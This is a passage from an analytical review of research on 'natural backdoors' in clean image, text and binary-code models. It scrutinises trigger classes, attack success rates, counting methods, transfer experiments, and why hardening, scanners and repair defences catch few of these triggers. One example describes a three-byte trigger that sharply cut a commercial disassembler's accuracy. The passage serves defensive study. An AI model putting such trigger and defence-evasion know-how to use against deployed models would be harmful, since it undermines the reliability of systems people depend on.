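Here n is the number of training functions, nₐ is the number in the class, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of functions inside and outside the class that contain the trigger. Classes with a high R₂ tended to have a high ASR. For example, the instruction `mov ebx, edx` made a model predict that a function's third input was an integer. Functions receive such an input in `edx`, and compilers often copy it to `ebx` to preserve it, so the instruction is common in these functions. But the model applies this association even when the code is doing something else.

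A three-byte trigger found on an open model also worked on the commercial disassembler DeepDi. Placing it before each function reduced DeepDi's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed functions and false alarms, from 91.64% to 16.67%. The developers acknowledged the problem.

The 2022 preprint by Tao and colleagues includes two models of this type, one for finding similar functions and one for naming functions. It reports attack success rates (ASRs) above 80% with five trigger instructions but gives no further details. *PELICAN*'s figures for the same tasks and number of instructions are consistent with this, but the research teams overlap, so they aren't an independent check.

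### Their place in the taxonomy

Names and instructions most resemble the token/word triggers for ordinary text, since they are separate, countable items. Renaming a variable complicates the count, however, because it changes every occurrence of the name, and a model may split the name into several tokens.

Code triggers also have to leave the program's behaviour alone. If x is the program, g(x) is the altered version and z is any input to the program, the condition is

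$$\mathrm{run}(g(x),z)=\mathrm{run}(x,z)\quad\text{for every }z$$

Limiting the number of changed tokens doesn't guarantee that a program will behave the same way, since changing one `==` to `!=` can reverse what it does. Requiring the same behaviour isn't enough on its own either, because it would still allow someone to rewrite the whole program.

The pragmatic definition could require a trigger to preserve the program's behaviour by setting the distance to 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for any difference. But each category in Tao and colleagues' scheme has only one regulation space and one metric, and code triggers need two limits at once.

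The condition can replace the human judge for some tasks, because two versions of a function that behave identically on every input, including malicious ones, have the same defects. It can't replace the judge for code summaries or search, where readers rely on names. Renaming can also be harder than it looks in a short example. `device_id` belongs to a structure that other parts of the program may use, so changing it in one function could stop the program from compiling.

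Neither study covers triggers made from the structure of source code, such as indentation or the choice of loop. Chen and colleagues expect these to exist, but gradient-based searches can't reliably find them because a gradual change to a loop doesn't produce a valid program.

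## What the prevalence figures measure

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how well one kind of trigger works on one model. Tao and colleagues measure how common natural backdoors are overall, reporting a total of 315 in 54 models, with at least one in every model. It is hard to tell exactly what they counted.

In the 2022 preprint, Tao and colleagues gave the same total for 56 models, including two that analyse compiled programs. The 2024 version leaves out those two and doesn't explain why. The reason may be that an overlapping team, Zhang and colleagues, had by then published *PELICAN*, a separate study of such models.

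The later version drops two models in which the preprint reports natural backdoors, yet the total is still 315. The total probably never included those two models, because both versions describe it as covering "all the four classes", which apply only to images. If it comes from the 40 image models alone, the average is about eight backdoors per model, rather than the six you get by dividing by 54.

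### The missing unit

If a search finds three patches that make one model answer "cat", "deer" and "truck" respectively, they could count as three backdoors or as one backdoor of the patch type. Neither version of the paper states which rule the team used or divides the 315 among the four classes. The 2024 version refers readers to an online supplement for some detailed results, so the rule may be there.

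An existing scanner found 65 natural backdoors in the downloaded models, all of them patches. There are only 40 image models, so if the team counted the scanner's results the same way as its own, a model can have more than one patch backdoor. The team may have counted universal and label-specific patches separately, counted each target class separately, or used some other rule.

Depending on the choice, the total of 315 could be a large or a small share of the possible cases. With 20 CIFAR-10 models, 11 trigger types, and a universal and a label-specific result for each, there are 440 results for CIFAR-10 alone, of which 267 have an ASR of at least 80%. If every target class counted separately, the universal searches on those 20 models would amount to between 1,100 and 1,320 attempts.

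The claim that every model has at least one backdoor is better supported. In the universal tests, each CIFAR-10 model had between four and eight trigger types with an attack success rate of at least 80%. On every model, one of those types was the composite trigger, which replaces half the picture. Even with composite triggers excluded and the threshold raised to 90%, each model still had at least one type that qualified.

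### How the threshold changes the ranking

Tao and colleagues do not publish a minimum ASR that an image trigger must reach to count as a backdoor. The table below shows how many of the 20 CIFAR-10 models reach each of three possible thresholds with the best universal trigger of each type.

| Class | Trigger | At least 50% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Patch | 20 | 17 | 11 |
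| I | Dynamic | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| I | Input-aware | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| I | Composite | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| II | WaNet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| II | Invisible | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| III | Blend | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| III | Reflection | 20 | 11 | 1 |
| III | SIG | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| IV | Filter | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| IV | DFST | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| All | | 185 of 220 | 118 of 220 | 84 of 220 |

At a 50% threshold, seven of the 11 backdoor types work on every model, so patches, reflections and faint noise all look equally common. At 80%, patches work on 17 models and reflections on 11. At 90%, reflections work on only one model. Blend triggers are less common than patches at 80% but more common at 90%, because most models are either very vulnerable to blend triggers or only moderately so.

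The order of the four classes changes too. The next table gives the share of each class's combinations of model and trigger type that reach the threshold.

| Class | At least 50% | At least 80% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90% | 64% | 49% |
| II | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| III | 95% | 47% | 23% |
| IV | 90% | 50% | 30% |

Class III is the most common class at the 50% threshold and the least common at 80%. Class II's share hardly changes between the two because its invisible type works on almost every model, while WaNet does not reach 50% on any. An average for Class II therefore describes neither type. The figure of 315 also covers other models and may use a different unit, so these shares are not a breakdown of it.

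A threshold can also make small differences look important. The three models that fall below the 80% threshold for patches have ASRs of 75.89%, 78.19% and 78.63%. Tao and colleagues correctly write that patches have an ASR above 75% on every model, but a threshold of 76% would exclude one.

Their claim that most of the 20 planted attack types also work without poisoning depends on the threshold too. Ten of the 11 image types reach 50% on more than half of the CIFAR-10 models, but only seven reach 80% on that many. For text, they searched only for inserted words, which resemble one to four of the nine planted types, depending on how closely the trigger has to match. Adding the image and text types gives 11 to 14 of the 20 at the 50% threshold and eight to 11 at the 80% threshold.

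### The best of several targets

Each universal ASR in the CIFAR-10 table is the highest from five or six randomly chosen target classes. A separate experiment suggests how much this choice can matter. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model, which they don't name, to resist triggers. Before retraining, its patch ASR was 94.99%, exactly the main table's figure for ResNet-18, but other triggers had much lower ASRs than the table lists for ResNet-18.

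| Trigger | Best result for ResNet-18 | Result before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 89.88% | 75.36% |
| Input-aware | 50.00% | 21.02% |
| Filter | 84.08% | 47.56% |
| DFST | 96.83% | 89.87% |

If this is the same model and the second column uses a single target class, the filter result fell by about 37 points when the team didn't choose the best target. Luck in the search could explain part of the gap. The composite result rose slightly, from 99.95% to 100%, so the two sets of figures can't come from exactly the same runs.

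Simple probability also shows how the best of several tries can make a trigger look more common. Let p be the share of target classes for which a good trigger exists, and n the number of classes tried. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of finding at least one good trigger is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

Dynamic triggers reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% on 13 of the 20 models (65%). With five targets tried per model, a 19% chance of success per target would produce that result if outcomes were independent. They probably aren't, because a weak model is likely to be weak for several targets, so the real share of targets is probably higher than 19%, though still likely well below 65%. The preprint gives a median ASR of about 70% for most dynamic triggers, so the typical target doesn't reach 80%.

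By the same calculation, if p were 19% and an attacker tried all ten classes, about 88% of models would have at least one good dynamic trigger. Even the best-of-five figure is therefore too low for an attacker who will accept any wrong answer.

### Why label-specific patches look both weaker and stronger

The preprint calls label-specific patches generally weaker than universal ones on CIFAR-10, yet they have the higher average ASR in its table.

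The two statements are based on different summaries of the results. The description comes from box plots, whose boxes show the middle half of each model's results. With five results, the box usually runs from the second lowest to the second highest, so the best result lies outside it. The universal table gives only the best result. The label-specific table presumably does too, although Tao and colleagues use the word "maximum" only for the universal table.

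Suppose five universal patches on a model have attack success rates of 82%, 84%, 85%, 86% and 88%, while five label-specific patches have 40%, 55%, 65%, 80% and 95%. The label-specific patches have a lower median (65% against 85%) but a higher maximum (95% against 88%). Results for different class pairs could easily vary this much, because a cat is much more like a dog than a lorry. The average of the maxima then shows how vulnerable the easiest pair to attack is, while the box plot better represents an ordinary pair.

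Three to five pairs are also too few to infer much about the rest, since ImageNet has 999,000 possible pairs of victim and target class. A trigger that fails for 45% of all pairs on a model would still have a 5% chance of working for all five randomly chosen pairs.

### Chance levels and test pictures

On CIFAR-10, the target class's own pictures can add 10 points to a universal ASR, so a trigger with an ASR of 50% may work on only 44% of the other pictures. An ASR of 55% would then mean that the trigger works on half of them. Applying a 55% threshold reduces the number of models with input-aware backdoors from 12 to 9, and the number with SIG backdoors from 17 to 16. The correction is negligible for ImageNet but large for film reviews, so a single threshold would set quite different standards for these models.

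WaNet has a zero in the threshold table because no warp was reliable enough to meet the threshold. The warps still had some effect, since even the lowest ASR, 18.90%, is almost twice the chance level.

The digits in the tables also suggest that the team didn't use the same pictures for every type. All 40 universal figures for dynamic and input-aware triggers are multiples of 0.02%, which fits a test on 5,000 pictures. A test on the full 10,000 would produce this pattern only by an extraordinary coincidence. In the label-specific table, WaNet has an ASR of 49.71% on a VGG13 model. That can't be a share of the 1,000 test pictures in one CIFAR-10 class, because any such share would be a multiple of 0.1%.

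This probably makes little difference to the averages. With 5,000 images and an ASR of 80%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. The choice of targets and the quality of the search matter far more, and reporting two decimal places overstates how precisely we know a model's vulnerability.

### What the size limits do to the counts

The counts also depend on the size limits borrowed from planted attacks, but some triggers would still count under much stricter limits. The natural patch on VGG16, for example, would count even if patches were limited to 1% of the picture. The tables of ASRs don't give the size of each trigger, so readers can't work out how many others would still count under a stricter limit. A graph of ASR against trigger size would show this for every possible limit.

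### How far the sample can be stretched

Tao and colleagues randomly drew 20 of the 36 normally trained ImageNet models on PyTorch's site and found a natural backdoor in every one. If four of the 36 had none, the chance of missing all four would be only about 3%, so the sample is good evidence that at least 33 have one. By the same reasoning, at least 30 of the 32 CIFAR-10 models in the two repositories probably have one.

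This calculation applies only to those collections. The 36 ImageNet models share one training set, and the 32 CIFAR-10 models share another, so the models in each group may have learned some of the same weaknesses. A random sample from PyTorch's site can't represent face recognition systems, medical classifiers or the private models that companies train on their own data. For text, the team didn't sample randomly but used every model available for three datasets in one collection.

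### What existing scanners found

Tao and colleagues ran three scanners for planted backdoors on the downloaded models.

| Search | Natural backdoors found | Types found |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 24 | Patches |
| ABS | 53 | Patches |
| Pixel | 65 | Patches |
| Tao and colleagues' own searches | 315 | All four image classes |

The Pixel method, which the preprint calls DualTanh, approximates the number of changed pixels with two curves. Some of the researchers who wrote the preprint also developed it.

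The gap between 65 and 315 mostly reflects the kinds of backdoor each search covered. The three scanners look for something like a patch, while Tao and colleagues also searched for filters, blends, faint noise and half-pictures. The table doesn't give the number of patches among the 315, so it can't show whether their patch search was better than Pixel's. Still, someone who checks a model only with these scanners will miss most of the natural backdoors that the wider search can find.

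The differences between the scanners are more informative, because all three looked for much the same thing in the same models. Pixel found nearly three times as many patches as Neural Cleanse, so a low count from Neural Cleanse would have been a poor guide to how many patches existed. The figure of 315 also depends on the searches used, and a better search could raise it.

### False alarms on clean models

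Natural backdoors can also make scanners flag clean models as poisoned. Tao and colleagues cite Ex-ray, a detection method from 2022, for this problem but don't give the rate of false alarms.

Even a moderate false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if planted backdoors are rare. If attackers have poisoned ten models in a collection of 1,000, a scanner that catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones would flag about 208 models. Only nine or ten of those would be poisoned, so more than 95% of the alarms would be false.

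A scanner's false alarm rate doesn't measure how common natural backdoors are. Neural Cleanse, for instance, can pass a model whose classes all have equally small natural patches. A developer can also lower the rate by making the scanner require a more reliable trigger before it flags a model, but the clean models it no longer flags still have the same weaknesses.

### Two results that seem to disagree

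In 2020, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter proposed smoothing a poisoned classifier to reveal a pattern resembling the planted trigger. They reported that the method did not break clean classifiers in the same way. When Tao and colleagues tried it on a clean ImageNet model, the resulting triggers had attack success rates of only about 2%.

No single failed search can prove that a model has no natural backdoor, and this one was designed to find planted triggers. Other searches found universal patches with ASRs above 80% on almost all of the 20 clean ImageNet models. A single working trigger is enough to prove that a backdoor exists. Failed searches would be stronger evidence that a model has none if many different methods failed on it, particularly methods that had succeeded on similar models.

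In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) mainly study poisoned models, and show that patterns quite different from the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor. As a baseline, they also applied the planted triggers to clean ResNet-18 and VGG-19 models. The attack success rate was about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, as expected by chance for datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. They conclude that the clean models have no "inherent backdoor region".

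The baseline shows that triggers chosen for poisoning don't work on models that have never learned them. The claim about natural backdoors is different. If G is the set of all triggers within the size limit, t is the required ASR and g₀ is the trigger that the attacker planted, the two findings are

$$\text{there is a } g\in G \text{ with } \mathrm{ASR}(g)\ge t,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ASR}(g_0)\approx\text{chance}$$

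A clean model can fail to respond to an attacker's coloured square and still respond to other patches. A colour patch of 8 by 8 pixels contains 192 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10⁴⁶² such patches. The attacker's square is just one of them, and there is no reason to expect a clean model to respond to it. On clean CIFAR-10 models, the patches that Tao and colleagues found by searching had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 88%.

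The term "backdoor region" adds to the confusion because Abad and colleagues at one point define it as all the internal features that the model classifies as the target class. By that definition, every model that can classify a picture as "cat" has a backdoor region for "cat", including a clean one. The relevant test is whether a small, fixed change can move most pictures into that region.

Their experiments on poisoned models don't settle that question for clean models either. They optimise a separate change for each picture, while a natural backdoor needs one rule that works across pictures. They leave the search for a single alternative trigger that works on many inputs to future work. Even a high success rate for separate changes would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because targeted adversarial attacks often succeed on ordinary models.

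One of their measurements could, however, provide a useful test. They calculate the average internal features of clean pictures, μ_clean, and of the same pictures with the trigger, μ_trig, and use the difference as a direction:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\mathrm{trig}}-\mu_{\mathrm{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

In a poisoned CIFAR-10 model, moving the features of 100 clean pictures in this direction, without changing the pictures themselves, raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. Researchers could repeat this test on a clean model, using a natural trigger they had already found. A similar rise would mean that the natural trigger works through a consistent internal shortcut, much like a planted one. Otherwise, the trigger might affect each picture differently, though it would still meet the definition of a backdoor.

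### Replications and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full count independently. Several other groups have found natural backdoors. For example, *BaDExpert* reports them in image models, and Wallace and colleagues found them in text models. These results support the claim that natural backdoors exist, but the groups used different searches and measures of success, so their results can't confirm the count of 315 or the relative frequency of the four classes.

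A partial replication would be fairly easy. Tao and colleagues published the random seed they used to select the models, and their selection left 16 ImageNet models and 12 CIFAR-10 models untested. Another team could search those 28 models with a fixed threshold for attack success rate, try every CIFAR-10 target class, and report every result, including failures. This would show whether the original rates hold for similar models and how much the ranking depended on the targets chosen.

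The prevalence figures provide little information about newer designs. The study includes only one vision transformer, which the team trained on CIFAR-10, and reports only one ASR for a trigger on it, 80.40% for one pair of classes. There don't appear to be comparable counts for collections of clean vision transformers, or for CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. A CLIP model can classify pictures using any list of labels that a user writes, so its natural backdoors could change with the list. A trigger that makes it classify pictures as "bird" when there are ten labels might fail when there are 1,000, or when the user replaces "bird" with the names of individual species.

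## What makes natural backdoors more or less common

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the training dataset, and less from the model's architecture or training method. Most of their evidence comes from transfer tests, in which they search for a trigger on some models and try it on others. If models with different architectures respond to the same trigger, a likely reason is that they learned from the same pictures.

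### Triggers that work on several models

The main test used eight CIFAR-10 classifiers from one GitHub repository. The team used 100 pictures to search for triggers that worked on VGG13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet at once, then tried those triggers on the other five models. They built one universal and one label-specific trigger for each of two classes, Class I (limited number of changed pixels) and Class IV (limited change in learned features). The target was always "cat", and the victim class for the label-specific triggers was "dog".

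Most of these triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% on the other models. The universal Class IV trigger had the lowest ASR, at about 50% on ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception v3. Chance would give 10%, so the models share some weaknesses.

However, the search favoured triggers that transfer, because each trigger had to work on three architectures at once and so couldn't depend on a quirk of any one of them. Tao and colleagues chose this method to avoid overfitting to a single model, which makes sense for finding shared weaknesses. But it doesn't show how many of one model's triggers would work on another.

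Four triggers with a single target class is also a small sample. We can't assume that dogs and cats are an unusually easy pair to exploit just because they look alike. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues define the distance between two classes by how hard it is to make a model misclassify most pictures of one as the other. In many downloaded models, they found distances that don't match how similar the classes look to people. For example, turtles can be closer to birds than cats are to dogs.

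In a smaller experiment, the team trained three CIFAR-10 models, each on a different random 80% of the training pictures, and searched each one for a Class I trigger with the same victim and target classes. The table shows how well each trigger worked on all three models.

| Tested on | ASR of model 0's trigger | ASR of model 1's trigger | ASR of model 2's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.20% | 85.90% | 81.60% |
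| Model 1 | 93.20% | 91.80% | 80.90% |
| Model 2 | 96.30% | 91.50% | 93.10% |

The triggers had an average attack success rate of 93.4% on their own models and 88.2% on the other models. Model 0's trigger worked better on model 2 than model 2's own trigger did, so the search had not found the best trigger for model 2.

All three triggers consisted mainly of blue pixels, which suggests that the models had learned the same association. Measuring how much blue each class's training pictures contain would help show whether that association came from the data. Wallace and colleagues did this kind of check by counting trigger words in their text data.

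The three training sets overlapped heavily, though. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so each model learned from 40,000, and any two models shared about 32,000. The experiment shows that replacing a fifth of the pictures makes little difference, but it didn't test a substantially different dataset.

### What else the models shared

The models in these tests also all had to distinguish the same ten kinds of object in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A patch that contains part of a cat might work on any model that recognizes cats, even one trained on completely different photographs. The eight models in the main test were also all convolutional networks.

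No test used a model trained on unrelated pictures as a control. Researchers could train the same architectures on another collection with the same ten labels, then try the CIFAR-10 triggers on them. If the triggers worked just as well, a peculiarity of CIFAR-10 would be unlikely to be the cause. If they failed, there would be much stronger evidence that the dataset was responsible. An easier test would use two non-overlapping halves of CIFAR-10, but both would share any bias from how the pictures were collected.

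Tao and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to similar low-level spurious features. They suggest that a more diverse dataset might help, perhaps one that includes a much larger set of unlabelled pictures, but they don't test this. A successful test would support their explanation better than any of the transfer results do, because it would change the supposed cause and measure the effect.

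Differences in training data also can't explain why some CIFAR-10 models are much more vulnerable than others. The 20 downloaded models learned from the same training set, yet the ASR of their best universal filter triggers ranged from 29.51% to 94.41%. Those differences must come from the architecture, the training or chance in the trigger search. The dataset could still explain why every model has some natural backdoor.

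### Architecture

Tao and colleagues tested the effect of architecture by building triggers on two models from one family and trying them on other models inside and outside that family. They did this for the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families of convolutional network.

The triggers from the VGG models had high ASRs on other VGG models. Outside the family, the label-specific Class I trigger kept a high ASR, while the other three did much worse. The DenseNet results were similar. The ResNet triggers worked reasonably well on ResNet-34. The two Class I triggers among them also worked on some models from other families, including VGG19 and DenseNet-121, but had low ASRs on VGG11 and VGG13.

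Tao and colleagues suggest that the ResNet triggers exploit features that models with more parameters usually learn. This explanation doesn't fit DenseNet-121, which has far fewer parameters than VGG11 but many more layers. The number of layers fits the results better, but a handful of models is too few to establish that it is the cause.

They also argue that the family results are evidence that natural backdoors come from the dataset, because triggers built on a diverse set of architectures should work on all models. The label-specific Class I trigger supports this, since it worked across families even when the search used only one. The other triggers are weaker evidence. All the models were trained on the same pictures, so if the pictures alone determined the weaknesses, triggers from VGG models should have worked about as well on ResNet models. More likely, the dataset contains many features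 a model could learn to rely on, and the architecture affects which ones it uses.

Results from the one vision transformer in the study strengthen this objection. A transformer differs from a convolutional network more than the convolutional families differ from each other. Tao and colleagues trained the transformer on CIFAR-10 and compared it with ResNet-50. A trigger found on the transformer that caused dogs to be misclassified as cats had an ASR of 80.40% on the transformer and 72.40% on ResNet-50. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer.

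They attribute the difference to the transformer's trigger containing features of the target class, which ResNet-50's random pixel patterns lack. This makes sense because any good classifier should respond to features of a cat. But a model trained on other cat pictures might respond to the same features, so successful transfer is weaker evidence that the dataset caused the backdoor. The random patterns look more like accidental associations, yet they rarely transferred even though both models were trained on the same data. The comparison includes only one transformer, so it casts doubt on the dataset explanation but doesn't rule it out.

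| Trigger found on | Tested on | Training pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks together | Five other convolutional networks | Same | ASR mostly above 70% |
| Model trained on 80% of CIFAR-10 | Model trained on another random 80% | About four-fifths shared | ASR of 80.90–96.30% |
| ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Same | Rarely worked |
| Vision transformer | ResNet-50 | Same | ASR of 72.40% for one class pair |
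| Any model | Model trained on unrelated pictures | Different | Not tested |

### Training settings

Tao and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one setting at a time. They tried two alternatives for each of six settings: batch size, number of passes through the data, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The retrained models' accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's. The team then tested the four triggers from the first transfer experiment on each retrained model.

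Batch size, the number of pictures the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, had the clearest effect. Reducing it from 256 to 128 or 64 lowered the ASRs by about 20 percentage points, though they remained at around 50% or more. The number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay made little difference. Switching to the Adam optimiser noticeably affected the universal Class I trigger, and changing the schedule affected the universal Class IV trigger.

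The search for these triggers used three models, including the original ResNet-18, so some drop on a retrained copy would be unsurprising. But several of the other retrained copies showed little change, which suggests that the drop with smaller batches is not just an effect of retraining.

Tao and colleagues tried old triggers on the retrained models and didn't report a fresh search, so their results don't show whether smaller batches leave a model with fewer natural backdoors. A model trained with small batches may have lost one weakness and gained another, and they suggest that it may have learned different low-level features. The experiment measures how well a particular trigger survives retraining, which is useful to an attacker who can't obtain the exact model. Chen and colleagues also retested an old trigger when they varied the training of a code model, so the same limit applies there.

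### Flat regions inside the network

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, propose a different explanation, based on how networks divide up the space of possible pictures. A solid patch sets certain pixels to fixed values and leaves the others alone. However much the original pictures differ, all the stamped ones belong to the set

$$\{\mathbf{x}: A\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{b}\},\qquad A=\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{m}),\quad \mathbf{b}=A\mathbf{t}$$

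where **m** is the mask, with values of 0 or 1, and **t** is the pattern. The matrix A keeps only the pixels under the patch, and the equation requires them to match the pattern.

A picture with only three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each pixel's brightness. A trigger that sets the third pixel to 0.8 moves every such picture onto the plane where the third value is 0.8. If the model assigns that whole plane to "cat", the trigger works on every picture. For real pictures, the equivalent is a flat slice with many more dimensions, which Wang and colleagues call a hyperplane.

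Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary networks can easily form flat regions, where the answer stays the same, because their neurons usually apply the function max(0, z). This function is linear as long as z stays on one side of zero. If a trigger keeps the inputs of many neurons positive, that part of the network behaves like a linear function and can give the same answer across a flat region. Many ways of dividing up the space fit the training data about equally well, so chance in training helps decide which models have these regions. Wang and colleagues also say that natural backdoors arise when a strong pattern in the training data accompanies one label.

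The training method NONE identifies neurons that behave almost linearly, removes training pictures that produce unusual values in them, resets the neurons and continues training. On average, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of planted triggers by a factor of 54.83, but that of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75. After a 1.75-fold reduction, a natural trigger with an ASR of 88% would still work on about half of the pictures.

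The explanation therefore seems to fit planted backdoors much better than natural ones. Even the cause of the modest improvement on natural backdoors is unclear, because NONE changes both the training procedure and the dataset. The geometric argument also applies only to triggers that set pixels to fixed values. A filter changes each picture according to its existing colours, so the filtered pictures needn't lie on any such slice.

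*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims more broadly that all trained networks contain directions in their internal features that someone could exploit as backdoors. If so, the choice of dataset could affect which directions are easiest to use, but it wouldn't remove the weakness altogether. Such a direction gives rise to a natural backdoor only if a small, fixed change to the input moves most pictures in that direction.

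### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer changes each training image, within a set limit, to make the model as wrong as possible, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. Tao and colleagues downloaded five adversarially trained ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, each trained with a different limit, ε, on the L2 norm of the change.

Models with small values of ε remained vulnerable to Class I patches, which had ASRs above 70%. This is understandable because a 22-by-22 patch that changes every colour value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an L2 size of about 19, far larger than the changes these models were trained to resist.

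With ε at 5, the search found only a patch much larger than the size limit, so the model had no valid Class I backdoor by the study's rule. But that model classified only 56.13% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 75.80% for a normal ResNet-50. A developer would rarely accept that loss of accuracy just to force attackers to use a bigger patch.

For Class IV, the ASR was 20.00% with ε at 1 (where clean accuracy was 70.43%) but 60.00% with ε at 3. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that training against stronger attacks doesn't necessarily protect better against natural backdoors.

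Both percentages are round numbers, which would fit a label-specific test on the 50 validation pictures of a single ImageNet class. In that case, the trigger would have worked on 10 pictures for one model and 30 for the other. The small number of pictures alone can't explain so large a gap, but the chosen class pair or a poor search on one model could. It would take several searches on each model to show whether resistance falls as ε rises from 1 to 3.

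These models learned from the same ImageNet pictures as the normal ResNet-50, with changes added during training, yet one of them had no Class I trigger within the limit. The original dataset therefore doesn't make such a backdoor inevitable. It may still contain features that both improve accuracy and serve as triggers, which would help explain why the most resistant model was the least accurate.

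### Model hardening as a test of the categories

Model hardening uses actual triggers instead of the worst small change to each picture. MOTH, the method that Tao and colleagues adapted, comes from *Model Orthogonalization*. According to *DECK* (2022), a paper on hardening models against triggers that cover the whole picture, MOTH searches for two triggers between a pair of classes, one that changes the first class to the second and one that does the reverse. It stamps them on the corresponding pictures and trains the model to keep the correct labels. ImageNet has 499,500 pairs of classes, too many to process in turn, so in each round MOTH picks the pair expected to increase class distance the most.

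Tao and colleagues replaced MOTH's trigger search with their own. They hardened a CIFAR-10 model with Class I patches, separately hardened it with Class IV triggers, and then searched each hardened model again. If the members of a class exploit the same kind of weakness, training against one should also protect against the others.

| | Original model | Hardened on Class I patches | Hardened on Class IV triggers |
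|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch ASR (Class I) | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic ASR (Class I) | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware ASR (Class I) | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite ASR (Class I) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter ASR (Class IV) | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| DFST ASR (Class IV) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Hardening on patches also reduced the ASR of dynamic triggers to 11.48%, close to the 10% expected by chance for a universal trigger. This is good evidence that patches and dynamic triggers exploit related weaknesses, although the two are also similar by construction, since a patch is a dynamic trigger that doesn't vary. The input-aware result adds little evidence because its ASR was only 21.02% before hardening.

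Composite triggers, which may not count as backdoors, don't fit the pattern. Hardening on patches had no effect on them, even though they share a metric with patches.

The two Class IV types have more in common. Hardening on Class IV triggers reduced the filter ASR to zero and the DFST (style) ASR by 54 points. A harmless universal trigger should still score about 10%, so the zero may mean that the search found no valid filter. DFST triggers still worked on more than a third of the pictures, so protection against one type doesn't guarantee protection against the other.

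Hardening a model against one class of trigger also gave it some protection against the other. Hardening on Class IV triggers reduced the dynamic ASR by 22.5 points, and hardening on patches reduced the DFST ASR by 16.6 points. The two classes may share some weaknesses, or any retraining of this kind may make a model slightly more resistant. A control model retrained for the same length of time on pictures with ineffective random triggers would help distinguish these possibilities.

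The results support a distinction between small local triggers and changes to the whole picture more clearly than they support the exact four classes. *DECK* makes a similar distinction between the fixed, patch-like triggers that MOTH targets and the pervasive ones that its own method targets. The experiment did not include Classes II and III. A particularly useful test would be to harden a model on the faint noise of the invisible type and then search it for blended patterns. The two types belong to different classes, but both spread a faint change over the whole picture, so hardening against one might well work against the other.

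The taxonomy is therefore a reasonable guide to which triggers to include in training, but including one type isn't enough to cover its whole class. The experiment used only one starting model and had no repeated runs, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

Tao and colleagues claimed in their 2022 preprint that hardening can remove the backdoors they studied while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. In the 2024 version, they say it might remove them "to some extent", which fits the table better. Hardening on patches lowered accuracy by 2.03 points, raising the error rate from 6.93% to 8.96%, so the model made about 29% more mistakes on clean pictures. The table also has no model hardened on both classes, which is what a developer would want, and the combined loss of accuracy could be larger.

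### Why other defences do poorly

Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are harder for defences to isolate because they exploit features the model learned for its normal task. Most defences against planted backdoors assume that the trigger is unrelated to that task.

The overlay test STRIP did even worse on label-specific Class I triggers than on universal ones. It missed fewer than 20% of label-specific triggers on only one of the 20 ImageNet models, compared with four models for universal triggers. Natural triggers may also be weaker than planted ones, which would make it easier for an overlaid picture to cancel their effect.

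Activation Clustering uses the model's internal features to split the pictures with one label into two groups, and treats good separation as a sign of triggered pictures. On the ImageNet models, the scores for sets with and without natural triggers overlapped, and many of the clean sets had higher scores. A class can contain two distinct kinds of ordinary picture, so a clear split doesn't necessarily mean that someone added a trigger.

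PatchCleanser fails for a more practical reason, since a mask large enough to cover a widely spread trigger may hide the object too.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean pictures, then briefly retrains the model. This can disable a planted backdoor that uses those neurons. When Tao and colleagues searched the pruned CIFAR-10 models again, Class I triggers worked as well as before and most Class IV triggers worked only slightly less well. This may be because natural triggers use the same neurons as ordinary recognition, which pruning can't remove without making the model less accurate. The team had limited the accuracy loss to 2%. Two other repair methods, ANP and NAD, gave similar results.
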